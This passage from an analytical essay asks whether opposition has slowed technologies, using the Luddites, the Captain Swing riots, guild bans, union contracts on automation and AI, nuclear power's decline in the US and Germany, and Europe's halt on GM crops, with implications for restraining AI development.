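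These numbers are very weak evidence. Harrison calls the ranges confidence intervals, but he estimated them after an afternoon's reading rather than calculating them from data, and each outcome happened only once. The estimates also depend on what counts as protest. Germany's Green party formed on an anti-nuclear platform, so a historian who includes the party might put the effect well above 30 points, while one who counts only the marches after Fukushima might put it near zero. Harrison says that he is unsure of his reading of the cases and that he has taken part in protests against AI, so his estimates are most useful as a summary of what one well-informed sympathiser thinks.

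### How each side chose its examples

Harrison and AI Impacts both looked for cases in which restraint had succeeded. Such cases can show that restraint is possible and suggest how it happens, but not how often attempts succeed. Estimating that would also require counting failures, such as the large protests in France in the 1970s, which did not stop the country from building more than fifty nuclear reactors. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger writes that most technologies are never banned, and that bans on frightening ones sometimes work but take a concerted effort.

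The catalogues also include many technologies that people delayed or dropped for reasons other than principle. Maas lists six delays and ten technologies that people abandoned or chose not to pursue. He clearly gives danger or a treaty as a reason for only three of the sixteen: exotic nuclear weapons and missile defences, weather control in war, and nuclear-powered aircraft. Cost also helped end the aircraft. Most of the others involve habit, politics, bureaucratic infighting or a change in funding, and he gives no reason for a few. Maas thinks moral concern or fear of the risks was decisive in only a few cases.

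Harrison left out some cases because opposition may not have been the main cause. The US Senate stopped paying for a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, in 1971. More than 30 groups had lobbied against it, but he thinks technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more. He says much the same about an American project to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. Grace included only technologies that she thought concerns about safety or ethics had slowed, so her list can't show how common such cases are. Human cloning is probably her best example of principled opposition, since many people would reject it even if it were safe, while opponents of nuclear power and geoengineering mostly talk about danger.

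Suleyman's evidence has a selection problem. People call a technology "general-purpose" only after it has spread through the economy, so all such technologies have spread by definition. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, according to Heninger. If the forecast had been right, people might now list nuclear power among the technologies that nobody could have stopped.

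A fairer test would start with a list made in advance. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Researchers could find out how many of the ones that never arrived had failed, how many had cost too much and how many had met opposition. Neither side of this debate has done anything like that.

It is also hard to say how long restraint can last. Heninger finds that most of the historical evidence is for worldwide pauses of about 50 years. But many of these rules date from the 1970s, so they have not had time to last much longer. Some may continue for another century or collapse next year. Fifty years would still be enough for most people who want to delay superintelligence.

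AI lacks several of the features that made restraint easier in the past. Maas mentions long projects that earn nothing until they are finished, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Frontier AI has several rival developers, who can sell each model while working on the next. AI Impacts adds that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. A rule that 95% of developers obeyed would be a great success for most technologies but might be useless for AI. However, Heninger points out that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of making AI chips, so a government would have few firms to regulate.

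### Inevitability as a political argument

The belief that AI is inevitable can affect what lawmakers try to do, whether or not it is true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach grouped the testimony into themes and found three ideas that technology companies promoted and senators took up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it.

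William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the experts' call for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush. Two of those experts, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the same hearing. Leach concludes that senators treated inevitability as a reason not to pass laws that would slow AI or limit the companies' power.

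Leach selected representative passages and did not report how often each idea came up, so the study can't show that the argument changed anyone's vote. Blumenthal was also willing to regulate. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a licence. He seems to have thought that AI could be regulated but not paused, which is a narrower position than the one Leach describes.

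Leach also notices that the companies called AI unstoppable and then warned that heavy regulation would stifle it. These claims are compatible only if regulation would stop AI in the United States while other countries continued. Supporting that view requires evidence about what rival governments would do, which the genie metaphor does not provide.

The journalist Karen Hao regards talk of inevitability as a political choice that closes off debate and protects a few companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI*. Drago notes that Mechanize is recruiting, and asks why a company would need to persuade talented people to work on something bound to happen anyway. Barnett and his colleagues could answer that they want to bring about full automation sooner, as they have said. But if hiring a few more engineers can do that, losing them should delay it.

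## Did workers who resisted machines slow them down?

Some workers who resisted machines held them back for decades, while others lost within a few years. Most wanted to protect their pay and their trades. This was true of the English textile workers who tried to stop particular machines with hammers two centuries ago. Few of them had the philosophical objections to automation that Ellul and Berry later raised.

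### What the Luddites wanted

On 11 March 1811, armed men attacked a stocking workshop at Arnold, near Nottingham, and destroyed its knitting frames. They said they served a "General Ludd", who almost certainly did not exist. By 1812 the attacks had spread to the woollen mills of Yorkshire and the cotton mills around Manchester.

The knitters around Nottingham objected to wide frames, on which employers made cloth to cut up and sew into cheap stockings, and to employers who lowered pay or hired people who had not served an apprenticeship. They did not object to knitting machines in general, which their trade had used for two hundred years. A letter of March 1812, which included a drawing of a gallows, warned one man not to give out work below the full price and proper size.

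In Yorkshire the croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth, wanted to get rid of machines. History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* traces their grievances to gig mills, which raised the nap of the cloth, and shearing frames, which cut it level. One letter gave an owner of shearing frames until the end of the next week to pull them down.

The government sent about 13,000 soldiers against the Luddites, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Breaking frames was already a crime, and in early 1812 the Frame-Breaking Act made it punishable by death, according to History Revealed's *Your guide to the Luddite movement*. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. Three had murdered a wool manufacturer, and they hanged the other 14 on a single day, according to Executed Today's *1813*. The main wave of attacks had already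 ended, partly because the economy had improved, but smaller ones continued until 1816.

The Luddites had some success at first. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay, and some small Yorkshire workshops took down their shearing frames. But according to figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, and the number of mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462. By then about a third of the croppers had no work. Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 100,000 twenty years later. The attacks might have delayed the machines, but the machines spread so quickly that any delay must have been short.

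In June 1816 Luddites destroyed more than 50 machines at John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Tiverton in Devon, which he may already have been planning to do. Many of his workers followed him, and the business continued to make lace by machine there.

### Bargaining by riot

In *The machine breakers* (1952), the historian Eric Hobsbawm argued that much machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered homes and small workshops, which made it hard to organise a strike or stop other people from taking their work. Breaking a knitting frame stopped production at once and prevented strike-breakers from using it. It also cost the owner money, which gave him a reason to settle. Hobsbawm distinguished workers who broke machines to get better pay, and who might have nothing against the machines themselves, from workers who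 attacked a machine because it replaced them.

His account fits the knitters better than the croppers, but both groups had lost peaceful ways to press their case. A 1799 act had banned trade unions and collective bargaining. Macmillan's *ZOOMING IN*, a textbook feature on the Luddites, notes that Parliament had also repealed many laws that regulated wages and apprenticeships or prohibited certain labour-saving machines.

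The croppers had an especially good legal argument, because an act from the reign of Edward VI banned gig mills. In the early 1800s they raised money for lawyers to get this act and other old woollen trade laws enforced. Employers asked Parliament to get rid of these laws, and it suspended them in 1803 and repealed them in 1809, less than three years before the attacks in Yorkshire began. The knitters also sought legal protection. In 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

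The government's response may have mattered more than the workers' anger. Machine-breaking was common in France too, as *Machine-Breaking in England and France* describes. In *The Path Not Taken* (2006), the historian Jeff Horn argues that it had more effect there because French manufacturers could not count on a revolutionary government to send troops against crowds. If he is right, machines spread faster in Britain partly because the government was willing to hang people who broke them.

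### The Captain Swing riots

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. The unrest spread across 45 counties, and the rioters often sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

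Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, either for farms that had one or from makers who listed their customers. They added machines mentioned in official surveys of farming, then compared the machines' locations with records of more than 3,000 riots. Across 9,674 parishes, the probability of a riot was 13.6% in those with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those with at least one.

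This comparison could mislead in two ways. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Or something else, such as poverty, may have made both machines and riots more likely. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil to isolate the effect of the machines:

1. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat.
2. Heavy clay soils in Britain were hard to farm, so farmers usually grew wheat on lighter ones.
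3. Parishes with light soil therefore got more machines, for reasons unrelated to how rebellious their labourers were. Before 1830 they had no more unrest than parishes with heavy soil.
4. In 1830–32 they had many more riots, and the machines are the most likely reason.

By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots. The records missed most machines, which would explain why this figure is so large when the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had a published advertisement for one. If the data include only about one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents about nine, and a single machine led to about 0.7 more riots.

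Labourers rioted less over machines when they had somewhere else to go. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth consider these two results suggestive, because the soil method works poorly on smaller groups of parishes.

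This is good evidence that machines caused riots, but not that riots slowed the machines. Hobsbawm and Rudé thought the riots had slowed them. Their 1969 book *Captain Swing* concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale and that the farm labourers had been the most effective machine-breakers of the century. An earlier discussion paper, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that in areas with riots, the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed "for decades thereafter". The published article leaves this result out of its abstract and conclusions, so it should carry less weight than the others. Areas with riots also had many unemployed labourers, so farmers there had less reason to save labour even without the riots.

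The labourers still plausibly achieved more than the Luddites, even though the courts sentenced 252 labourers to death and transported hundreds to Australia. Soldiers could guard a few large mills but not thousands of barns. The machines also saved farmers less than they seemed to, because farmers paid local taxes to support the labourers the machines had put out of work. Some Norfolk magistrates even advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the government rebuked the magistrates.

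The riots probably delayed the use of threshing machines by one or two decades in parts of southern and eastern England. From the 1840s, portable steam engines made threshing by machine much more attractive. The riots also didn't stop engineers elsewhere from improving the machines. In 1837 Hiram and John Pitts, two brothers in Maine, patented one that both threshed and cleaned grain.

### Guilds and rival towns

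Some craftsmen had used legal powers to hold machines back for longer. In much of Europe, guilds decided who could practise a trade in a town and often how. The historian S. R. Epstein argued that guilds helped new methods spread, because they trained apprentices and their members travelled. In *The European Guilds* (2019), the historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that they accepted inventions that suited their members and blocked those that threatened them. Both could be partly right, since a master weaver had reason to welcome a better tool but oppose a machine that would replace him.

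The ribbon loom threatened ribbon makers because one person could use it to weave many ribbons at once, and ribbon makers across Europe demanded bans. According to Karl Marx's *Capital*, Cologne prohibited the loom in 1676, Hamburg's government had one burned in public, and an imperial edict of 1685 banned it throughout Germany. The emperor renewed the edict in 1719, and Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765. This delay of about 80 years was far longer than any the Luddites could have achieved.

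But the ban did not reach Basel, in Switzerland. The merchant Emanuel Hoffmann brought a ribbon loom there from the Netherlands in the 1660s. The city allowed such looms despite opposition from local ribbon makers, and became one of Europe's main producers of silk ribbon. The German guilds kept the loom out of their own workshops but could not stop people elsewhere from using it.

In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (2020), Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente argue that the timing of industrialisation depended on how strongly towns competed, as well as on the size of the market. If a guild controls weaving in an isolated town and blocks a new loom, customers have to keep paying the old price, and the weavers keep their incomes. But if a good road connects the town to another that has adopted the loom, customers buy the cheaper cloth, and the weavers lose work whether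 or not they allow the machine at home. The economists use this to explain why England industrialised so much earlier than China, where guilds faced less competition from nearby towns. Many other things differed between the two countries, so the theory is easier to accept for neighbouring towns than for China and England.

Woollen workers in the west of England delayed spinning and weaving machines, but Yorkshire took over much of the trade and many of the jobs they were defending. In *Before the Luddites* (1991), Adrian Randall describes how the western workers resisted the machines more strongly than those in Yorkshire, where small family workshops could use some of the same machines themselves.

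Resistance therefore lasts longest when workers have legal power and their employer cannot move the work or lose it to a rival. The Luddites had neither advantage. The German ribbon makers had legal power but could not keep out competition for ever. The labourers of 1830 had little legal power, but their employers could not move the wheat fields, which may help explain why the labourers did better than the croppers.

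### Contracts that limit automation and AI

Dockworkers have both advantages, because they can legally strike and their employers cannot move a port inland. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days at US ports from Maine to Texas. Its new contract raises pay by 62% over six years and runs until 30 September 2030, according to Chirls in *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The employers agreed not to introduce fully automated terminals or equipment during that time. A union official quoted by Supply Chain Dive defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction".

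In return, the final agreement gives employers more freedom to modernise ports, but they must hire new workers when they do (Fortune, 2025). When the strike ended, the union had opposed even partial automation if it would hurt existing jobs (Fortune, 2024). Port operators complain that they are falling behind more automated ports such as Rotterdam and Singapore. This competition is weaker than it was between weaving towns, because a container bound for Atlanta can't be unloaded in Rotterdam. But shippers can send some cargo through Canada or Mexico, which limits how much delay and expense a union can impose.

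Contract limits on automation also depend on enforcement. The ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority in 2025, alleging that automated cranes had gone up in Norfolk without the consultation its contract required. The authority, a state agency, replied that the contract did not bind it, because a separate company employed the dockworkers. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed the union to refile, according to Chirls, in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*. On the West Coast, dockworkers' unions have turned to legislation. In March 2026, Washington State made permanent its ban on using public money for fully automated cargo equipment, including equipment that a person monitors remotely. Ports there can still buy such equipment with private money.

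Hollywood's writers won their first limits on AI after a long strike in 2023. Studios may not require writers to use AI, and must tell them when any material they are given was produced by AI. Studios also can't, for example, give someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Know Your Rights*. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

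The writers renewed these terms in April 2026, with more than 90% voting in favour (Los Angeles Times, *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios*, 2026). The new contract, which lasts until 1 May 2030, also requires a studio to notify the union if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, but its *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* mentions no right to refuse the licence and no guaranteed payment.

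The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, got stricter rules in its 2026 contract on "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real people but aren't copies of anyone in particular. A studio that wants to give a human role to a synthetic must notify the union and bargain, and the synthetic must bring "significant additional value" compared with a living actor or a digital copy of one. If the studio breaks these rules, the union can seek damages greater than an actor's pay, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* calls the "additional value" test very subjective, and arbitrators will have to decide what it means. More than 90% of those who voted in June approved the contract, but only about 19% of eligible members took part, according to the Associated Press' *Actors’ union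 approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

These contracts limit how particular employers use machines in one trade, but they don't limit development, because the companies that build cranes and AI models have not signed them. While the actors' contract is in force, an AI company can still train a better video model and sell it to advertisers, foreign studios or YouTube creators. If enough trades won similar terms, AI companies would lose some of the income that pays for chips, but Hollywood alone is too small a customer to make much difference. Some labour groups now also protest directly against AI companies.

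The contracts for the dockworkers, the writers and the film and television actors all expire between 1 May and 30 September 2030. A strike threatens a studio only if the studio needs the strikers, and by 2030 studios may need far fewer of them. The actors' contract partly guards against this by barring studios, during a strike, from using an actor's digital replica for work that would need the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do. But the contract summary includes no similar ban on synthetic performers, which are not copies of real actors.

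## How did public opposition hold back nuclear power and genetically modified crops?

The opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops were neighbours, voters and shoppers, so they could sue, lobby, elect new governments and refuse to buy. Dockworkers and actors, by contrast, can bargain only over machines in their own workplaces. Although the technologies already worked and large companies were selling them, public opposition held them back in several countries.

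### How delay made American reactors expensive

Fuel for a nuclear plant is cheap, but building the plant costs billions of dollars before it sells any electricity. Delays are therefore expensive for the owner, because interest builds up on the money borrowed for construction. Suppose a utility borrows $5 billion at 10% a year and spends it evenly during construction. It will owe about $6.4 billion on opening day if the work takes five years, and about $9.3 billion if it takes twelve.

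In the late 1960s, residents near Chesapeake Bay in Maryland objected to a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, partly because they feared its warm waste water would harm the bay. They sued the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1971 a court ruled that the commission had to consider environmental harm properly before licensing a plant. The commission's new rules affected 88 reactors that were awaiting permits or already under construction, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). The lawsuit did not stop Calvert Cliffs, which opened in 1975 and is still running.

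Regulators also issued more guides to acceptable design and construction, from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Some changes applied to half-built plants, so builders had to tear out and redo finished work. American plants completed in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months to build. By the late 1970s, the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months.

Opposition could therefore reduce the number of reactors without anyone banning them:

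1. Local people and environmental groups challenge plants in court and at licensing hearings.
2. Regulators make stricter rules, some of which apply to plants already under construction.
3. Builders redo work and wait for approval, while the utility pays interest.
4. Nuclear electricity becomes more expensive, so utilities order fewer plants.
5. Builders and suppliers get less practice, which makes the next plant more expensive still.

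Reactors can cost more when a country loses practice at building them. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion together. The US energy department blamed this partly on inexperienced workers, since the country had barely built a reactor for 30 years. The second reactor cost less than the first.

But building more reactors doesn't always make them cheaper. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the four standard designs that American utilities built most. Costs rose for all four as utilities built more of them, and for three, the first plant was the cheapest.

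### Other reasons for the American decline

Utilities had ordered reactors because they expected demand for electricity to keep growing fast. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that by 2016 the United States would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors. About 500 would have been enough to generate all the electricity Americans used, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Utilities also had trouble raising money, and many could burn cheap coal instead.

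US utilities postponed or cancelled about half of their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* reports that they placed their last order of the century in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Orders therefore began to collapse before the first serious accident and the largest protests in the United States.

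Poor management also slowed construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite interviews indicating that skilled workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or had to wait for another crew to get out of the way.

Regulation's share of the added cost is hard to determine. For one common reactor design, 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 was in indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and administration. Safety rules caused some of this, but so did bad planning. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked more closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attribute about 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspections and similar interference with work on site. Another 30% or so came from research and redesign, and most of the rest from crews working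 less efficiently. Some of the redesign was also for safety, so regulation's full share was probably above 30%. Protesters weren't responsible for all of that, since engineers had their own reasons to want safer reactors.

Other countries built reactors without such a steep rise in cost. Pielke gives these figures as "overnight" costs, which leave out interest by assuming construction takes no time, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

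| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 (1960s) | Up to nearly $11,000 (finished after 1979) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun by the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun between the 1980s and 2004) |
| South Korea | About $3,500 (begun in 1972) | $1,762–2,061 (begun in 2008–13) |

French costs rose too, but much more slowly. France repeatedly built the same 900-megawatt reactor, usually taking 65 to 90 months for each, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from four competing manufacturers. South Korea settled on one design in 1984 and had one state-owned company build it repeatedly.

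Most of these figures come from a dataset of 349 reactors described in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The institute supports nuclear power and concludes that nothing about the technology makes costs rise. Arnulf Grubler and other critics object in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that overnight costs, which leave out interest, are incomplete and misleading. The criticism is fair, because leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay. Eash-Gates and colleagues also note that hardly anyone has independently checked costs in Japan, South Korea or China.

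Public opposition probably made American reactors considerably more expensive, and it helped discourage utilities from ordering more. But orders would have fallen sharply in the mid-1970s even without it, because utilities had planned for far more electricity than customers would use.

### Three accidents

A warning shot is an incident that reveals a technology's danger before the worst has happened. On 28 March 1979, part of the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and nobody has shown that it killed anyone. Yet according to Pielke, reactors that were under construction at the time and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

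The accident can't have caused all of the extra cost of reactors that opened in the 1980s, because costs were already rising before it. According to the Cato Institute, costs had risen by 190% among the 48 reactors that builders started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident.

The accident did give local governments something close to a veto. Regulators began to require a detailed evacuation plan for the area around each plant and expected local officials to help prepare it. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that people could not safely escape an accident at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and refused to take part. The utility finished the plant for roughly $6 billion but never ran it commercially. In 1989 it agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar, and electricity customers paid much of the cost.

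On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year. Their government closed the existing plants and allowed no new ones (Hinderstein, *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, 2026). Italy had only a few reactors, which made them easier to give up.

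In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), the economists Makarin, Qian and Wang compare many countries before and after Chernobyl and find that growth in the number of reactors fell immediately and permanently, mainly in democracies. They think companies and unions that depended on fossil fuels took advantage of public fear. In the United States, donations from the fossil-fuel industry were correlated with votes against nuclear power only after the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but were no more likely than others to speak about public safety in general.

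This is good evidence that some opponents were protecting their own interests, though the results are preliminary. It explains less about the decline of nuclear power in the United States, because American utilities had placed their last reactor order eight years before Chernobyl.

The meltdowns at Fukushima, caused by an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011, had their biggest political effect outside Japan in Germany. Germans had been fighting reactors since the 1970s. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, near the French border, and the utility never built it. Elsewhere in Germany, opponents delayed construction using the courts, nuclear waste law and the powers of the states, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. In 1998 the Green Party entered the national government, which soon negotiated the closure of every reactor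 by about 2022.

Angela Merkel's government weakened that plan in 2010 by letting newer reactors run into the 2030s. After Fukushima, about 250,000 people marched against nuclear power. The government took eight of the 17 reactors offline almost at once, and by the summer parliament had voted to close all of them by the end of 2022. *Revisiting the Exit from Nuclear Energy in Germany with NLP* (2024) summarises earlier research on the public debate in those months, which argued that opposition parties helped bring about the change by building on doubts some government politicians had already expressed, avoiding a fight along party lines.

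Protest was just as widespread in France, according to Resources, but French opponents had fewer ways to use it to delay construction. The government decided on a huge building programme in 1974, after oil prices soared, and a state-owned company carried it out. France now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, which compares countries across Western Europe, concludes that neither hostile public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

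A warning shot therefore seems to help opponents most when they already have a plan and some power to carry it out. Germany had an exit plan from 2000 that it could return to within weeks, and Italy's constitution let citizens force a referendum. France had neither and kept its reactors after both Chernobyl and Fukushima.

People may also draw different lessons from an accident. After Chernobyl, operators around the world set up an association to inspect each other's plants, and engineers fixed the worst faults in other reactors of the same type. Much of the public concluded that nobody should use reactors at all. Fear of accidents may even have made accidents more likely, because it discouraged new plants and utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement. Makarin and colleagues find that these older plants have more incidents.

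### What Germany's exit cost

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open.

1. They collected hourly data from 2010 to 2017 on demand, weather, fuel prices, wind and solar output, and how much electricity power plants produced.
2. They trained a computer model to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions.
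3. They ran the model with the closures and again without them. The difference between the two results is the estimated effect of the closures.
4. They converted the extra coal and gas into pollution, and used earlier health research to estimate how many people the pollution killed.
5. They valued each death at $7.9 million, a figure based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

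The closures cut nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal plants replaced a little over half of this, and most of the rest came from gas and imports. The extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. In total, the closures cost about $12 billion a year, including these deaths and the damage from an extra 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually.

The economists also estimated the deaths using readings from air monitors near power plants. This method put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths a year, instead of $8.7 billion. They prefer the higher figure because it covers more pollutants. But in the published version, Jarvis and his co-authors (2022) lowered their estimate of the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it still from deaths caused by air pollution.

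The campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates the total since 2011 at 24,000 deaths, or roughly 1,600 a year. It assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost nuclear electricity until 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Jarvis and colleagues' finding that gas and imports replaced some of it.

Closing reactors did reduce the risk of an accident and the amount of new waste, but Jarvis and colleagues say that even the largest estimates of these benefits are far below $12 billion a year. This comparison is uncertain because nobody can measure the probability of a very rare disaster precisely. The result also depends on Germany's decision to keep burning coal. If Germany had closed its coal plants before its reactors, many of the people who died from the pollution would have lived.

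Coal and imports replaced most of the nuclear electricity Germany lost, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables, according to *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022). The economists made this allowance to test an obvious defence of the exit, that it encouraged Germany to build more wind and solar power. They assumed that without the exit, renewable output would have been 30 terawatt-hours lower by 2017.

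In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the exit from nuclear power. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, but nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

Makarin and colleagues estimate that the decline in reactor building after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution. They warn readers not to take the number literally, and they couldn't put a value on the accidents that the decline may have prevented. They also assume that countries would have kept building reactors quickly if Chernobyl had never exploded, which is doubtful for the United States.

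Coal kills so many people that opposition to nuclear power probably did more harm than good wherever people burned coal instead. Even Yudkowsky and Soares say on the If Anyone Builds It website that it would be "tragic and absurd" to hold back energy but not superintelligence.

### Countries that have changed course

Several governments have now turned back towards nuclear power, mostly because they want secure, low-carbon energy. South Korea dropped its plan to phase out nuclear power in 2022, and Sweden lifted its limit on the number of reactors in 2023. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025. That year the Italian government proposed a law to allow nuclear power again, and the Swiss government proposed ending its ban on new plants. Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima but has restarted more than a dozen. France never abandoned nuclear power, and its government now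 wants six more reactors, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard.

Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023 and has not reopened any. Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, was a minister in Merkel's government in 2011. She now calls Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake", according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026).

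A country can change a law much faster than it can rebuild an industry. Italy has had no working reactor since 1990, so even if it allows new ones, the 1987 vote will have kept nuclear power out for more than 40 years by the time a plant opens.

### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by changing a plant's genes in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Companies began selling GM crops widely in the mid-1990s. Most either survived a weedkiller that farmers sprayed on the field or produced their own insecticide. These traits saved farmers work and money but gave shoppers no obvious reason to want the crops.

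Europeans did not reject GM food immediately. In 1996 two British supermarkets, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling tomato purée clearly labelled as made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well.

But in March of that year, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. In the autumn, American soybeans arrived in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained GM soy. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the imports. Activists in Britain and France pulled up experimental crops, and newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food".

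Supermarkets then did much of what the campaigners wanted. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco made similar announcements in 1999, and the tomato purée disappeared from the shelves. Supermarkets saved very little money by using GM ingredients, and they could lose worried customers to a rival that banned them. Competition, which usually pushes companies to adopt a technology, therefore pushed them to drop this one. Harrison describes the result as activists overcoming corporate interests, which they did partly by turning food retailers against seed companies.

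A few governments were able to stop the European Union (EU) from approving new GM crops. Approval normally required a large majority of member countries' votes, and bigger countries had more votes. Approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. These five of the 15 members had enough votes to prevent the required majority. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have pushed some approvals through anyway but chose not to. People call the halt a *de facto* moratorium because no law ever established it.

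### The trade ruling and the national opt-outs

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and a WTO panel ruled largely in their favour in 2006. The panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, which had caused "undue delay". It also found that six EU countries had banned particular GM products without properly assessing the risks. It did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU was wrong to require approval.

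By then the EU had started approving GM crops again, beginning with imports of a sweetcorn in 2004. But companies still found it almost impossible to get permission to grow GM crops there. The German company BASF waited more than a decade for approval of a potato with starch for making paper and glue, which came in 2010. In 2012 it gave up selling the potato in Europe and moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina.

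In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make its members agree on GM crops and passed a directive that let any member country ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons such as farming policy or land use, without showing that the crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wales, opted out within months. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, has had any lasting success on European farms, and Spain grows nearly all of it.

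GM crops spread elsewhere. Farmers worldwide grew less than 2 million hectares of them in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019, more than three-quarters of that in the United States, Brazil and Argentina. Europe has helped pay for this expansion by importing tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, much of it GM, to feed its animals. EU law does not require a label on meat or milk from animals fed GM crops, so European shoppers who avoid GM food may still eat pork from pigs raised on GM soya.

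### Gene editing

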